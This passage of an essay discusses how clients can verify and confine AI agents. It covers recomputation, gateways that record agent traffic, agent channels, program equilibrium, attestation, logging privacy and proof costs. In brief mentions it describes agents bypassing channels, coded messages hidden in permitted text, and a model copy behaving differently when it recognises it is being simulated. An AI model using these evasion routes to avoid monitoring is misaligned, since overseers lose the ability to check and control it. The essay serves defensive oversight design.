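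A record of one computation cannot prove that another never happened. Cankaya's method provides a little evidence because batch size affects rounding, so a provider that secretly processed extra requests alongside the client's could leave a detectable difference. But the effect disappeared in some tests with long texts, and the content of the other requests never affected the result. The method also could not detect a second agent on a different machine.

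### Routing every action through a recorded channel

The client can prevent some breaches instead of relying on fines. In the bug-fixing job, it could run the agent's tools on a machine that can connect only to the code, the test server and the provider's model. A gateway records every request and blocks any to other destinations. The agent then can't send the code to a stranger, so the contract needs no detection rate or fine for that breach. If the model runs in a trusted execution environment, the provider's own staff shouldn't be able to read the code either.

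Chan, Wei and colleagues discuss a related idea, the *agent channel*, which keeps agents' traffic to an online service separate from everyone else's. The service could then apply special rules to agents or cut them all off in an emergency. But agents can increasingly use websites made for people, so a channel works only if agents have good reason to use it or can't easily bypass it.

Restricting an agent makes it less useful. A coding agent that can't reach the internet can't look up an unfamiliar error or install a missing library. The client could approve each request for access, but people tend to ignore warnings that come too often. A stored copy of the most common documents and libraries avoids some requests at little risk.

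The gateway must also work as intended, unlike OpenAI's supposedly isolated test environment in the Hugging Face incident. Even a working gateway can let through messages hidden in permitted text. Exact recomputation limits what a provider can hide in the choice of words, because each word must match the model's own output, but it doesn't stop the model itself from writing a coded message.

### Agents that read each other's code

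If an agent's program determines its actions, another agent can read the program instead of watching what the agent does. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in 2004 under the name *program equilibrium*. In his model, each player submits a program, and each program receives the other program's text before choosing an action.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. When mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0, two players that submit this program get 1 each. If one player switches to a different program, the other's program defects, and the player that switched gets at most 0. Neither gains by switching, even though they play only once and nobody observes their actions. Tennenholtz showed that programs can support any feasible outcome that gives each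 player at least what it could guarantee itself.

The rule of cooperating only with an exact copy is fragile, because one extra space in either program leads both to defect. In 2014, Mihály Bárász, Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues studied programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other will. Two such programs cooperate even if their texts differ, although each one's choice depends on the other's. This result relies on Löb's theorem, which holds that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P.

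Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simpler program in 2019. With a small probability, say 5%, it cooperates outright. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright, and the cooperation passes back up the chain. This takes 20 runs on average. A program that always defects gets an average payoff of 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 against it, compared with 1 for cooperating.

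Reading a neural network's weights does not yet give the same assurance. The weights are billions of numbers, and no known method can derive from them what a large language model will do in every situation. Chan, Wei and colleagues describe meaningful guarantees about a system's behaviour as an active area of research. An agent could run a copy of the other's model, much as Oesterheld's program does, but this shows only how the copy behaves in the situations tested. The real agent may also have different instructions, or the copy may behave differently if it recognises that it is in a simulation.

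The reader must also know that the code it reads is the code that will run. Attestation can establish this, but a provider may refuse to show its code. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a way around this refusal, in which a language model inside a trusted execution environment checks the secret code for known weaknesses and publishes a score tied to the code's hash. The score's reliability depends on how well the model assesses the code.

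A designer can make better use of program equilibrium by putting the promise in ordinary code around the model. For example, a short program could block delivery of a fix until the scanner has run. The other party can read and attest that program, and it works regardless of the model's preferences. It can guarantee that the scan runs, but not that the agent thinks carefully about the findings.

### Confidentiality and cost

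Records create risks for the people they describe. Chan, Ezell and colleagues warn that logs of agents' activities may amount to logs of their users' lives, which governments or deployers could misuse. Business customers also pay for providers' promises not to retain their data. In 2024, Google's "no-logging" option for its language models kept logs for only 72 hours. Logs kept so briefly could be deleted before anyone discovers a breach. The breach of the Australian Medicare portal may have gone unnoticed for about eight weeks.

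Hashes can ease this conflict. The client keeps the full transcript, gives the enforcer only its hash, and reveals the relevant part if a dispute arises. Chan, Ezell and their co-authors also suggest giving investigators access to only the records and detail they need.

A provider may object that an auditor would need its secret weights. The auditor could rerun the work inside a trusted execution environment, but this brings back the need to trust the hardware. The provider could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which is slow.

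The overhead is easier to justify if the client doesn't apply every method to every answer. The client can require attestation for all answers, which reduces throughput by a few per cent, and ask an auditor to rerun a sample. Since processing finished text is three to five times faster than generating it, rerunning a tenth of the answers would take roughly 2% to 3% of the time spent generating them all, plus the time to reread the prompts. The client could reserve zero-knowledge proofs for disputes. At the speeds reported in *zkLLMPoT*, proving a disputed passage of 512 tokens from a 13-billion-parameter model would take a little over two minutes, if the provider had committed to its weights before the job began.
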